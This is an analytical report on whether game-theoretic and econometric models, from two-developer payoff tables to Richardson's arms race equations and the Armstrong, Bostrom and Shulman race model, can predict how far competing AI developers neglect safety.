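# Can quantitative models predict racing and safety neglect among competing AI developers?

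## What a prediction about an AI race would have to say

An AI race is a contest between AI developers in which the reward for being first, or ahead, is large enough to make speed valuable in itself. The contestants may be companies or the states behind them. Most writers have in mind a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most or all of the mental work that people do now. Each contestant has to decide how much time, money and staff to put into safety work, which includes testing a system before release, studying how it might fail or escape control, and building safeguards. Effort spent on safety mostly takes away from the effort to get ahead. The question is whether an observer who knows who is competing, how close they are to one another and how they regard each other can compute how much safety work they will do.

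For about a decade, researchers have used games and equations to model competition among AI developers, and older research on arms races provides more models. Most reflect a worry about safety neglect, which means that a developer spends less effort, time or money on safety than it would without rivals. This comparison is essential. If a developer does little safety work because it sees little danger, it may be making a terrible mistake, but rivalry did not cause the mistake and a model of racing cannot explain it.

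### Two developers, two speeds

Suppose two developers, Alpha and Beta, each choose once between going carefully and rushing, without seeing the other's choice. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) sets up a game of this kind for two countries, and its arithmetic works equally well for two companies. The numbers below are made up to fit that arithmetic.

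Whoever reaches AGI first receives 10. The other receives 2, since a loser can still use some of what the winner has built. At equal speeds each has an even chance, worth 6 on average. A developer that rushes while the other is careful wins three times in four, which is worth 8 to the one that rushes and 4 to the careful one. But rushing also brings a risk of disaster, and a disaster would hit both of them whoever caused it. Put the expected cost of that at 1 each, whether one rushes or both do. Subtracting it gives this table, with Alpha's payoff first in each cell:

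| | Beta is careful | Beta rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha is careful | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Alpha rushes | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

If Beta is careful, Alpha gets 7 by rushing and 6 by being careful. If Beta rushes, Alpha gets 5 by rushing and 3 by being careful. Rushing is therefore a dominant choice, one that is best whatever the other side does. The same is true for Beta, so both rush and each gets 5, although both could have had 6. That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Mutual care is not an equilibrium, because either developer could move from 6 to 7 by rushing while the other stayed careful.

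The risk of disaster in the table is a shared hazard, a risk that one developer creates and all of them bear. When Alpha alone rushes, it gains 1 and Beta loses 3. The table also shows safety neglect, because Alpha would go carefully if it had no rival. It would then be sure of its 10 and would lose 1 by rushing.

This is the prisoner's dilemma, which the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher developed in 1950 at RAND, an American research organisation. People usually have this structure in mind when they say that nobody can risk slowing down.

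### The same story with other numbers

The order of the payoffs can also change when the prize and the odds of winning stay the same and only the hazard differs. If the expected loss from disaster is 3 instead of 1, rushing against a careful rival brings 5, which is less than the 6 from mutual care. If the loss is 1 when one developer rushes but 5 when both do (perhaps because neither then has time to catch the other's failures), the order changes again. Abraham and colleagues assume the loss is the same however many developers rush, and they list a loss that varies with that number among the assumptions that would change the game.

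| Game | Cost to each if one rushes | Cost to each if both rush | Both careful | Rushing alone | Careful alone | Both rush |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Chicken | 1 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 1 |

The stag hunt is named after hunters who can catch a stag together or settle for a hare alone. It has two equilibria, one in which both developers are careful and one in which both rush, and both developers prefer the first. Each developer's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so with these numbers Alpha should stay careful as long as it thinks the chance of Beta rushing is below one in three. In chicken, named after drivers who steer at each other to see who swerves, the stable outcomes are those in which one developer rushes and the other stays careful.

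The three games differ most clearly in how Alpha responds to learning that Beta has started to rush. In the prisoner's dilemma, Alpha was going to rush anyway. In the stag hunt, the news leads Alpha to rush, and in chicken it leads Alpha to be careful. So a modeller who correctly identifies two rivals, one prize and a common danger, but gets the hazard wrong, can also get the direction of the response wrong. These are only three of the possible games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) counts 144 strategically distinct games for two players with two options each, or 12 if the players are in identical positions.

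Even perfect knowledge of the payoffs may not be enough to predict what happens. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) points out that equilibrium analysis identifies stable outcomes but not which strategy the other player will choose. A model with two equilibria therefore gives two possible outcomes, though an extra fact can sometimes narrow them down. When one state leads the other, for example, the paper's model has a region called Subversion, where the leader pauses and the laggard races.

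### Which game is it?

People who write about AI disagree on this, mostly by argument rather than measurement. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, hold that a race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start from a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and restraint against a racer 0. They lower mutual racing to 1 because they argue that the catastrophic risks are worse than racers admit, and racing alone to 3 because they argue that victory may not bring domination. They conclude that racing is no longer dominant, which is true only in the strict sense. On their revised numbers, racing still never does worse than restraint, and it does better if the other side races. They ask readers to attend to the ordering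 of the payoffs rather than the figures, but their conclusion depends on a tie in that ordering between racing alone and mutual restraint.

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) varies the chance that building a weapon destroys everything. In its basic arms race, a weapon costs 1 unit, and a player with more weapons than the other takes the other's 10 units. When the chance of destruction is 50 percent, each player does best by copying the other, as in a stag hunt. With Grace's payoffs, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt at 45 percent, and above 90 percent neither player would build at all.

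The essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* gives the switching point a formula. If doom is $k$ times as bad as winning is good, mutual restraint becomes stable once the chance of doom passes $1/(1+k)$: 10 percent when doom is 9 times as bad, 1 percent when it is 99 times as bad. How awful it would be to lose the race does not enter into it. In Abraham and colleagues' game it does. There, rushing is dominant when

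$$(0.5 - x)(A - B) > c,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the payoffs for finishing first and second, $x$ is a careful player's chance of beating one that rushes, and $c$ is the cost of the shared hazard. The two disagree because they mean different things by care. In the essay a careful player does not build, so if both are careful nobody wins and nobody loses. In Abraham and colleagues' game somebody always gets to AGI, and care only means getting there more slowly.

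Roussel and colleagues assume that a racing state runs a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. For two evenly matched states in a winner-take-all race, with fairly low uncertainty about the technology, their formulas make a mutual pause stable once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. The essay's formula, at the same 15 percent risk, requires catastrophe to be about 5.7 times as bad. Neither model looks unreasonable, yet their thresholds differ by a factor of more than three, and nobody has measured the actual ratio, which decides whether states pause or race. Measuring it would require finding out how decision-makers themselves weigh the two outcomes because, as Roussel and colleagues say, states act on the danger they perceive.

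### Direction, probability, size

A model can be useful without specifying all of this if its claims are no stronger than its inputs. The weakest useful claim is a directional prediction, that one quantity rises or falls when another changes, without an estimate of how much. Abraham and colleagues offer one in a longer version of their game, where AGI arrives with some probability in each round and both sides earn interim returns until it does. They find that cooperation is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, provided the prize outweighs the hazard and careful work earns higher interim returns than rushing. But even the direction can depend on which game the developers are in. If the hazard outweighs the prize and rushing earns the higher interim returns, their inequality reverses, and a higher chance of AGI in each round favours careful work.

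A probabilistic prediction is more specific. The chicken table has a third equilibrium, in which each developer rushes with probability one third. Over many such races, neither developer would rush in four-ninths of them, exactly one would in another four-ninths, and both would in the remaining ninth. No single race could refute this prediction, so a researcher would need a long run of similar contests to test it. Those are easy to arrange in a laboratory, but a race to AGI may happen only once.

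A point prediction states the size or date of an outcome precisely enough to be clearly wrong. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three racing laboratories that pass through the takeoff, the period of very rapid AI progress, in 18 months. A common rule on how much research they do would lengthen it to 69 months. Both durations are precise enough to be tested, but at most one of the two scenarios can happen and be measured. The durations also come from an illustrative calibration, meaning that the modeller chose parameter values so that the model reproduces figures fixed beforehand.

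The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has an exact threshold. When the maximum risk exceeds about 13.2 percent, two players who always choose the safe option can expect a higher total payoff than two who never do. But the unsafe option is more tempting in every round, both above and below the threshold. The threshold marks precisely where the dilemma begins, but it doesn't forecast what people will do once they are in it. We can learn that only by observing them.

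### Fitting the past and facing the future

Suppose a historian finds that half the developers rushed in a set of past two-way rivalries. A modeller can make the equilibrium share of developers that rush exactly one half by lowering the loss for both rushing in the chicken table from 5 to 4. The model then fits the data perfectly, but the fit is very little evidence for the model because the modeller chose the 4 to produce it.

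An out-of-sample test checks a model on data that nobody used to build or fit it. The modeller finds a new set of rivalries in which the prize for first place is 11 instead of 10. The most important part of the test is keeping the 4 unchanged rather than refitting it to the new data. Before counting how many developers rush, the modeller writes down the share that the table implies, which is five in eight. If only half still rush, that counts against the model.

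Arguments about AI races often don't make testable predictions. Roussel and colleagues suggest that a moratorium on superintelligence may be closer to states' self-interest than people assume, because the perceived harm from losing control is rising. Their evidence includes an open letter of March 2023 with over 30,000 signatories, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that November, and the founding of government safety institutes. All of this was public before they wrote in May 2026. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed in September. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, it audits safety but sets no limit on speed. It is hard to see how the accord could count against their claim, since they gave no date and didn't say how much closer a moratorium was.

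### What could count as neglect

A prediction also has to concern something that outsiders can observe. The safety level in Roussel and colleagues' model is the chance that the winner's system causes no catastrophe. It is 0.85 for a state that races and 1 for a state that pauses. Researchers can't observe this probability directly, but they can hope to observe inputs and practices that should correlate with it.

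The obvious first measure of safety effort is staff, either the number of people doing safety work or their share of the workforce. But it is hard to decide whom to count, because much of the work that stops a model from doing harm also makes it more reliable and easier to sell. A company can therefore change the count by renaming a team. Headcount also doesn't measure how good the people are or how much of their testing is now done by software.

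Developers can inflate a count of safety staff by changing job titles. It is harder to inflate the compute, or processing power, that they give to safety research, but companies rarely publish how they divide it. The share given to safety can also mislead. If a developer cuts that share from 20 to 10 percent while its total compute grows fourfold, its safety compute doubles. Whether this is neglect depends on whether the danger grew faster than the safety compute.

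Testing time, the interval between finishing an AI system and releasing it, seems closest to haste as the quantitative models define it. The release date is public, but usually only the company knows when the system was finished, and a shorter interval may reflect better tools as easily as skipped checks. Delayed releases are an unreliable sign of restraint, because a chip shortage or a stubborn bug can cause the same delay, and a developer that tests early and well may never need to postpone a release.

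The remaining option is to track whether developers keep their commitments. These are public and dated, so they come nearest to a ready-made test. For example, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling systems more capable than people, a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite reporting that it broke the promise. But a developer that makes no promises can't break any, so a count of broken promises can make the most careless company look the most dependable.

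Safety neglect is the gap between what a developer does and what it would do without rivals. Every measure of it has the same problem, which is that no one can observe how the same developer would act without rivals. The best available substitutes are to compare one developer before and after a competitor catches up, or to compare similar projects that face different amounts of competition.

The next sections cover Lewis Fry Richardson's arms race equations, the race model of Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, an evolutionary race game, and economic models from 2025 and 2026 of AI laboratories. Later sections review evidence on national and group loyalty, on scientists racing to publish protein structures, and on what AI developers did between 2023 and 2026. The report then judges the models against the general record of forecasting social outcomes.

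## Richardson's arms race equations and the military spending data

Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953), an English physicist, meteorologist and Quaker, began to describe the causes of war in equations while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020) observes in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* that those equations have led to far more empirical work than game theory has, because papers on arms race games mostly use history to motivate the mathematics rather than to test it. Most models of AI races are games, so Richardson's model is the best place to look for a long record of testing.

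Richardson's equations describe how much each side arms but don't include safety work. Anyone using them to predict safety neglect would have to add an assumption about how a faster build-up affects safety. But studies of military spending do show how well researchers have managed the simpler task of measuring how strongly one rival responds to another.

### The two equations

Let $x$ be the level of arms on one side and $y$ the level on the other, usually measured by yearly military spending. Richardson wrote the rate at which each level changes as

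$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ky - ax + g, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = lx - by + h.$$

In the terms $ky$ and $lx$, the reaction coefficients $k$ and $l$ measure how strongly each side's build-up responds to its rival's level of arms. The terms $-ax$ and $-by$ are the burden of a side's own arms, which Richardson called fatigue. Arms are expensive, so the more a side has, the harder it is to keep adding. The terms $g$ and $h$ are standing grievances, which would lead a side to arm even if neither had any weapons. A negative value means that the side is content.

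The race settles when $ab$ is greater than $kl$. Suppose the second side permanently adds one unit of arms. The first side stops changing when $x = (ky + g)/a$, so its resting level rises by $k/a$. That raises the second side's resting level by $l/b$ times as much, so the original unit leads the second side to add another $kl/ab$ units. If this ratio is less than one, each round adds less than the last and spending approaches a fixed level. If it is more than one, each round adds more, and two sides with grievances will arm without limit.

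Because this condition depends on $k$ and $l$ only through their product, a pair can be stable even when one country reacts strongly to the other, if the other reacts weakly enough. With $a = b = 1$, $g = h = 10$, $k = 2$ and $l = 0.4$, the product $kl$ is 0.8, and the two levels settle at 150 and 70.

Two contented countries with no quarrel can also end up in a race. With $g = h = -10$, $k = l = 1.1$ and the burden still at 1, they disarm if both start at 80 but arm without limit if both start at 120. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes on the equations, quotes Richardson's opinion that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is really defensiveness. In the model, this means that observers mistake a high $k$ for a high $g$.

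### How far a small error goes

Now let the two sides be identical, with $a = b = 1$, $g = h = 10$ and $k = l$. Each side's final level, if there is one, is $10/(1-k)$. The table shows each side's level of arms when both start from zero.

| Reaction coefficient | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 20 years | After 50 years | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 39 | 86 | 99 | 100 |
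| 0.95 | 9.8 | 44 | 126 | 184 | 200 |
| 1.1 | 10.5 | 65 | 639 | 14,741 | none |

If a forecaster estimates the reaction coefficient at 0.9 and the true value is 0.95, the forecast of where the race ends will be wrong by a factor of two. If the true value is 1.1, the forecaster will predict a stable rivalry and get an unlimited race. Early observations help little, because spending in the three cases differs by only about a tenth after a year, and real budgets can easily vary by that much for unrelated reasons.

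The problem is worst near the threshold. Farther away, with a coefficient of 0.5, the final level is 20, and an error of 0.05 only moves it to about 22. A stronger reaction on either side raises the final level of both in every stable case with positive grievances, so the model can support a directional prediction even with quite rough inputs. A point prediction needs nearly exact coefficients unless the rivalry is far from the threshold.

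A forecaster also has to know what each side is reacting to. If each side responds to the gap between the rival's arms and its own, so that $ky$ becomes $k(y - x)$, the race always settles. With a coefficient of 1.1, which gave unlimited growth in the table, both sides now stop at 10. Richardson considered this version inadequate because arms races do happen, though he had no doubt that such rivalry had some effect. It seems quite open which version fits AI developers better, since the reward in a race depends on being ahead, and therefore on the gap.

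### Four points before 1914

Richardson tried the model on the defence budgets of France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. The alliances were similar in size, so he gave them the same reaction coefficient and the same burden. He also let cooperation offset arms, by subtracting from each side's spending a fixed allowance for its trade with the other. If $U$ and $V$ are the two sides' budgets, adding the equations gives

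$$\frac{d(U+V)}{dt} = (k - a)(U + V) + \text{constant}.$$

If the model holds, a plot of the yearly increase in total spending against the total itself should be a straight line. These are the totals, in millions of pounds:

| | 1909 | 1910 | 1911 | 1912 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total of the four budgets | 199.2 | 204.8 | 214.9 | 238.7 | 289.0 |
| Increase on the year before | | 5.6 | 10.1 | 23.8 | 50.3 |

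Five totals give four increases, so the test has only four points. Richardson plotted each increase against the average of the two totals it connects, and the points fall very close to a line with a slope of about 0.73 a year. Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point* (2016) quotes a passage in which he admitted to being "incredulous about the marvelously good fit". He concluded that foreign politics in those years fell between "the predictability of the moon and the freedom of an unmarried young man".

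The line predicts no growth when total defence spending is about £195 million. Richardson took this to be the amount that goodwill between the alliances would have offset. The alliances spent £199 million in 1909. On his account, if they had spent about £4 million less, Europe would have disarmed instead of going on to an arms race.

Richardson presented this in 1938, fitting the model to events long past, but his figures allow a small out-of-sample test. A line fitted to the first three points alone predicts a total of about £290 million for 1913, close to the true figure of £289 million, though three points are very few and Richardson chose the form of the model already knowing the outcome. Continuing the four-point line gives about £397 million for 1914 and £631 million for 1915, but the war began in the summer of 1914, so there are no peacetime budgets to compare with those figures.

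The good fit is much weaker evidence that the alliances were reacting to each other. By adding the two sides together, Richardson removed the information about who responded to whom. The slope gives only $k - a$, so $k$ could be 1.73 and $a$ could be 1, or $k$ could be zero and each alliance's spending could have driven its own growth. Smith calls this an identification problem, meaning that different models imply the same data. Steadily accelerating budgets could come from a military-industrial complex inside each country, or from both sides responding to a third country. Britain, for example, was in a naval race with Germany at the time and does not appear in Richardson's table.

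### India and Pakistan

Later researchers had longer data series and analyzed each side's spending separately. They usually estimate each equation as a regression in which the change in a country's spending depends on its rival's spending, its own recent spending and other influences such as national income. The data support a Richardson race only if the coefficient on the rival's spending, called the reaction coefficient, is positive and statistically significant.

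Military budgets tend to rise together even without an arms race, because prices and national incomes rise, so a correlation between them is weak evidence of one. Researchers therefore also test for cointegration, a stable long-run relationship between two series that each drift over time. If two budgets are cointegrated, they may diverge for a few years, but the gap between them (suitably scaled) tends to close again.

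India and Pakistan, hostile neighbours since 1947, provide the best evidence for Richardson's equations. *The Prisoners' Dilemma and Regime-Switching in the Greek-Turkish Arms Race* (Smith, Sola and Spagnolo, 2000) reports that stable, cointegrated reaction functions are fairly easy to obtain for them, in contrast to Greece and Turkey. Smith's later review reports evidence of a stable action-reaction process in their spending from 1962 to 1997. That process seems to have broken down after 1997, at about the time both countries went nuclear. Forecasts based on the earlier data would therefore have become unreliable just as the rivalry became more dangerous.

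Even the years that seem to fit Richardson's equations are open to dispute. Oren (1994), in *The Indo-Pakistani Arms Competition*, found that India and Pakistan each responded to high levels of armament in the other with low levels of their own, and to low levels with high. According to Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith (2007), in *The Demand for Military Expenditure in Developing Countries*, earlier studies of the two countries had found every possible combination of sign and significance for the reaction coefficients. Oren added an index of hostility based on records of events between the two countries. Hostility raised military spending, and the reaction coefficients became negative once he accounted for it.

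A negative coefficient means that a country spends less when its rival is better armed. Oren (1995), in *Capability and hostile behavior in arms race models*, makes a general case for expecting this counterintuitive result. Oren argues that states use strength as a clue to intentions. A strong state can be somewhat hostile without meaning much by it, but the same behaviour from a weak state suggests real determination. If governments worry more about intentions than about power, a weaker rival looks more threatening than an equally hostile stronger one.

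A reader can doubt that story and still accept the statistical problem behind it. If a border crisis leads both governments to spend more, then in a regression with no measure of hostility, the increase will look like each side reacting to the other's budget. A forecaster relying on that regression would expect a cut by one side to lead to a cut by the other, but neither will cut until relations improve.

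### Greece and Turkey

Regressions testing for an arms race between Greece and Turkey have been disappointing, even though the two NATO members have long been antagonists and look like natural candidates for one. Smith and colleagues describe coefficients with the wrong sign, missing cointegration, and results that change with small details such as the exact definition of the data. *Is there an Arms Race between Greece and Turkey?* (Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith, 2005) discusses the estimation problems at length. It reports some form of cointegration, or long-run link, between the two countries' military spending, but not the kind that Richardson's model implies, in which each side arms against the other.

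Smith, Sola and Spagnolo tried an alternative that resembles the two-by-two games used for AI. Each year, each country chooses a high or a low share of national output for its military. Because nobody can observe the payoffs, the researchers used spending records to estimate the chance of each choice given what both countries had done the year before. They used a regime-switching model, which assumes that a series moves between a few distinct levels and estimates both the levels and the chances of moving between them.

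Their data cover 1958 to 1997. Greece's low level was about 4.4 percent of output and its high level 6.5 percent, while Turkey's were 3.9 and 5.3 percent. The periods separate quite cleanly:

| Greece | Turkey | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 1958–60, 1968–73, 1989–97 |
| Low | High | 1961–67 |
| High | High | 1974–83 |
| High | Low | 1984–88 |

If Turkey were playing tit-for-tat, it would do each year whatever Greece had done the year before. The researchers clearly rejected this hypothesis, as well as the one in which Greece copies Turkey. They then tested whether each country has its own chances of switching levels, whatever the other is doing. This model fitted almost as well as the unrestricted one, with only four probabilities instead of twelve. They interpret this to mean that political and bureaucratic inertia keeps a country at whatever level it has reached.

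The evidence against tit-for-tat is more convincing than the evidence for independence. The pair changed state only five times in forty years, which is very little data for estimating how one country's switches depend on the other's. The two countries also moved to high spending together in 1974, when Turkey invaded Cyprus. The invasion was plainly part of a conflict between them, even if neither was responding to the other's budget.

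Their model does give a probabilistic forecast. Once both countries are at the low level, there is about an 88 percent chance that both will still be there a year later. If that figure holds every year, the chance that both stay there for five years is only slightly better than even. Inertia is a good basis for predicting next year's spending, but a much poorer one for predicting when spending will change.

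### Many countries at once

One pair of countries supplies few observations, so another approach is to use a panel, which follows many countries over many years. Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith (2007) studied 98 developing countries from 1981 to 1997. Their 2008 paper, *Determining Military Expenditures*, repeats the analysis with a different data source for 136 countries, rich and poor, from 1988 to 2003. In both papers, they estimate how the share of output a country spends on its military changes with its rivals' total spending. They first assume that every country reacts the same way, then let the reaction differ for each country that had rivals.

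| | 1981–97 | 1988–2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction to rivals, if the same everywhere | 0.039, clearly above zero | 0.008, could be chance |
| Countries with their own estimate | 48 | 35 |
| Clearly positive | 19 | 8 |
| Clearly negative | 5 | 5 |
| Could be chance | 24 | 22 |

Even the stronger average, a coefficient of 0.039, is small. It means that when rivals spend 10 percent more, a country's military share of output rises by about 0.4 percent of its former value. Individual estimates also vary widely, from −2.5 to 1.9 in the earlier period. India and Pakistan are not a textbook arms race here either, because Pakistan's estimated reaction in the later period was clearly negative. Sixteen years is a short series, and the 2008 paper warns readers to treat the individual values with extreme caution. Nobody could use numbers like these to forecast what a particular country will do.

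The 2007 paper also separates two reasons why the total spending of a country's rivals might rise. An existing rival might spend more, or a former friend might become a rival. When the researchers added a marker for the years each changing hostile relationship lasted, the effect of rivals' spending shrank and could have been due to chance. Like Oren's result, this suggests that hostility matters at least as much as the rival's budget. It isn't conclusive, because the markers leave out relationships that stayed hostile throughout the period, such as the one between India and Pakistan.

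In the later panel, a country's military share rose with the spending of neighbouring countries, whether or not they were rivals. The researchers suggest that governments may be copying one another's purchases or responding to a common danger such as a nearby war. Something similar could easily happen among AI companies. If every laboratory speeds up when a new method starts to work, an observer who tracks only their spending will see what looks like a race.

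### Why the coefficients do not stay put

Dunne and Smith (2007) review work of this kind in *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races* and conclude that theory gives no reason to expect constant parameters, and that the empirical literature largely confirms that they are not constant. This is because a reaction coefficient summarises how strongly a government responds to a rival's budget, and that response depends on what the money is for and whether the government thinks the weapons are meant for use against it. More spending on soldiers' wages may alarm nobody, while the same sum spent on missiles near the border would. The government's judgement also depends on the state of relations, so a new treaty or a change of leader can alter it suddenly.

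The burden coefficients are no more reliable. Smith points out that $a$ and $b$ could measure economic exhaustion, the speed at which a country moves towards its chosen level, or bureaucratic inertia. The equation is the same in each case, but there is no reason for the three to change together. A forecaster who doesn't know which of them produced last decade's estimate can't judge whether it will still hold after a recession or a change of government.

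The form of the equations can also be wrong for some technologies. Smith cites an argument by Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator that the Richardson approach should not be applied to weapons with increasing returns, where each additional unit of effort yields more than the last. There may then be several equilibria, and the weaker side may do best to switch to another kind of weapon. AI would have increasing returns if better systems speed up the work on their successors.

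Richardson said his equations show "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Any forecast from them therefore applies only if people don't stop to think, and people who fear a race have good reason to do so. This condition also makes the model hard to refute, because a forecast may fail only because people stopped to think, and not because the equations are wrong.

Researchers also can't easily tell when a statistical test has refuted the model. To run one, a researcher has to choose a measure of arms, an exchange rate, a time lag and a list of other influences. If the model fails the test, any of those choices may be at fault rather than the model. The researcher can also keep trying combinations until one confirms what they already believed, though an out-of-sample test would guard against that.

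### From arms races to war

Richardson hoped to explain wars, but his equations do not model the decision to fight. He took unlimited growth in arms as a sign of war, and a critic replied that it might more naturally mean bankruptcy. By Richardson's own count, historians mentioned an arms race in connection with only 10 of 84 wars between 1820 and 1929, though he thought they might have missed some.

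The modern debate intensified in 1979, when the political scientist Michael Wallace argued that arms races were very likely to end in war. Critics objected to his methods and choice of cases. Most researchers now accept that arms races are dangerous in some circumstances, but still disagree about whether the races help cause wars or are merely a symptom of the hostility that does. Richardson thought the dangerous races were those that accelerate. Few people have tested this, because later work mostly looks at how fast spending rises each year, not whether that rate is increasing.

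A Richardson model of AI laboratories would have the same gap. Even a perfect forecast of their spending would not give the probability of a disaster, which depends on how dangerous the systems are and what the laboratories do to reduce the danger.

### The case for keeping the model

Despite this record, Smith defends the equations as a way of organising thought, comparing them to supply and demand curves, which help economists reason about markets even when nobody can write down the exact curves. Richardson did not specify what $x$ and $y$ are, so they can stand for warships, warheads or even feelings of hostility, and the two sides can be countries, alliances or terrorist groups. A researcher who applies the model to a new rivalry has to decide who is reacting to whom, how quickly, and what would make them stop, which are good questions to ask about AI companies too.

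The same freedom makes the model hard to test, but it can be avoided. In 1979 the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs described arms races between species, such as foxes and rabbits, in very similar terms and without equations. But they stated exactly who was racing (lineages, not individual animals) and over what period. They also explained why one side might respond more strongly than the other, since a rabbit that loses the chase dies, while a fox that loses only misses a meal. A modeller of AI races could also specify whether the racers are companies, research teams or governments, and which of them has most to lose.

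Richardson had more success with other questions about war. He found regularities in how deadly wars are and how often they break out, and Smith notes that later researchers have widely replicated both. Those results concern large numbers of wars, whereas an arms race is a series of decisions by a few governments at a particular time. Smith suggests that such decisions may not follow any systematic regularity.

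## The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an eight-page technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models a race to build the first true AI. Competitors choose only their level of safety, which Richardson's equations leave out. Several later models extend this one.

The model has $n$ competing teams. Each has a capability $c$, which represents its talent, money and other resources. This value is random, with every value between 0 and a maximum $\mu$ equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$ and otherwise works safely.

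A team's own success is worth 1 to it and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's success is worth $1 - e$, where $e$ is enmity, or how much less the team values a rival's success than its own. The team doesn't mind who wins if $e = 0$, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if $e = 1$.

The maximum capability $\mu$ determines how much skill matters relative to safety precautions. Complete safety lowers a team's score by one point, whatever the value of $\mu$. If $\mu$ is 10, two teams' capabilities differ by more than three points on average, so skipping precautions rarely changes who wins. If $\mu$ is 0.1, the winner depends almost entirely on the teams' precautions.

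A team with no rivals would choose complete safety, because it would win anyway, so all the danger in the model is safety neglect.

### When nobody knows who is ahead

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when research groups knew what staff and money they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Since nothing distinguishes the teams, they all choose the same $s$ in equilibrium, and each wins with probability $1/n$.

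Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$. Its score rises by $\varepsilon$, and its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. This is the same for any number of teams, because with more rivals there are more to overtake but each is less likely to be the one in front. Winning instead of losing raises the team's payoff from $(1-e)s$ to $s$, a gain of $es$. The expected benefit of the cut is therefore

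$$\varepsilon \cdot \frac{es}{\mu}.$$

The cost comes from the races that the team would have won anyway, a fraction $1/n$ of them, in which it now runs an extra risk $\varepsilon$ of disaster. That cost is $\varepsilon/n$. In equilibrium no team gains by moving in either direction, so benefit and cost are equal:

$$\frac{es}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en}.$$

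If $\mu$ is at least $en$, even a team at complete safety would not benefit from taking fewer precautions, so every team stays at $s = 1$. Otherwise the risk of disaster is $1 - \mu/(en)$.

The derivation also explains why a crowded race is more dangerous. A team gains as much from cutting corners however many rivals it has, but its expected loss from its own carelessness shrinks as more teams join. With ten teams, each wins only one race in ten, and its carelessness can cause a disaster only when it wins.

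Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might reach the equilibrium in small steps, each responding to the others' cuts in safety. With two teams, $\mu = 1$ and $e = 1$, the best reply to a completely safe rival is a safety level of about 0.82. The best reply to 0.82 is 0.70, the next replies are 0.62 and 0.57, and the sequence approaches 0.50. At that safety level, each team's expected payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.50 if both had stayed completely safe.

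### Learning one's own strength, and the rival's

Now suppose each team knows its own capability $x$ but not anyone else's. Strong teams can afford to be careful because they will probably win anyway, while weak teams win only if the others are weak too. The same balance of benefit and cost gives

$$s(x) = \frac{x}{e(n-1) + 1},$$

up to the limit of 1. With two teams at $e = 1$, each chooses a safety level equal to half its capability. The most capable team always wins, and if $\mu = 1$ its capability is two-thirds on average, so the average safety level of the winner is one-third.

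When every team knows every capability, only the gap $\Delta$ between the best team and the second best matters. To overtake a leader with safety level $s$, the second team has to reduce its own safety to just below $s - \Delta$. Winning that way is worth about $s - \Delta$ to it, while letting the leader win is worth $(1-e)s$. The two are equal when

$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

The leader chooses a safety level of $\Delta/e$, or 1 if $\Delta$ is larger than $e$, because more caution would give the second team a reason to overtake it. A leader with a lead $\Delta$ of 0.2 chooses 0.2 when enmity $e$ is 1, and 0.4 when enmity is 0.5.

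Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall risk of disaster. These are the results of the formulas for $\mu = 1$:

| Teams | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.22 |

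### How much depends on enmity

With two uninformed teams, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk of disaster from 50% to zero. A small increase in enmity would bring the risk back, because 0.5 is the highest level at which complete safety is worthwhile. At 0.6, the risk is 17%.

Nobody has measured enmity, $e$, for an AI developer. Experimenters have estimated some kinds of hostility between nations and groups, but not how a laboratory ranks a rival's success against a catastrophe. Researchers could ask a team for the highest risk of disaster it would accept in order to win, if the alternative were a rival's safe success. In the model, that risk equals $e$, because a rival's safe success and a win with a probability $e$ of disaster are both worth $1 - e$.

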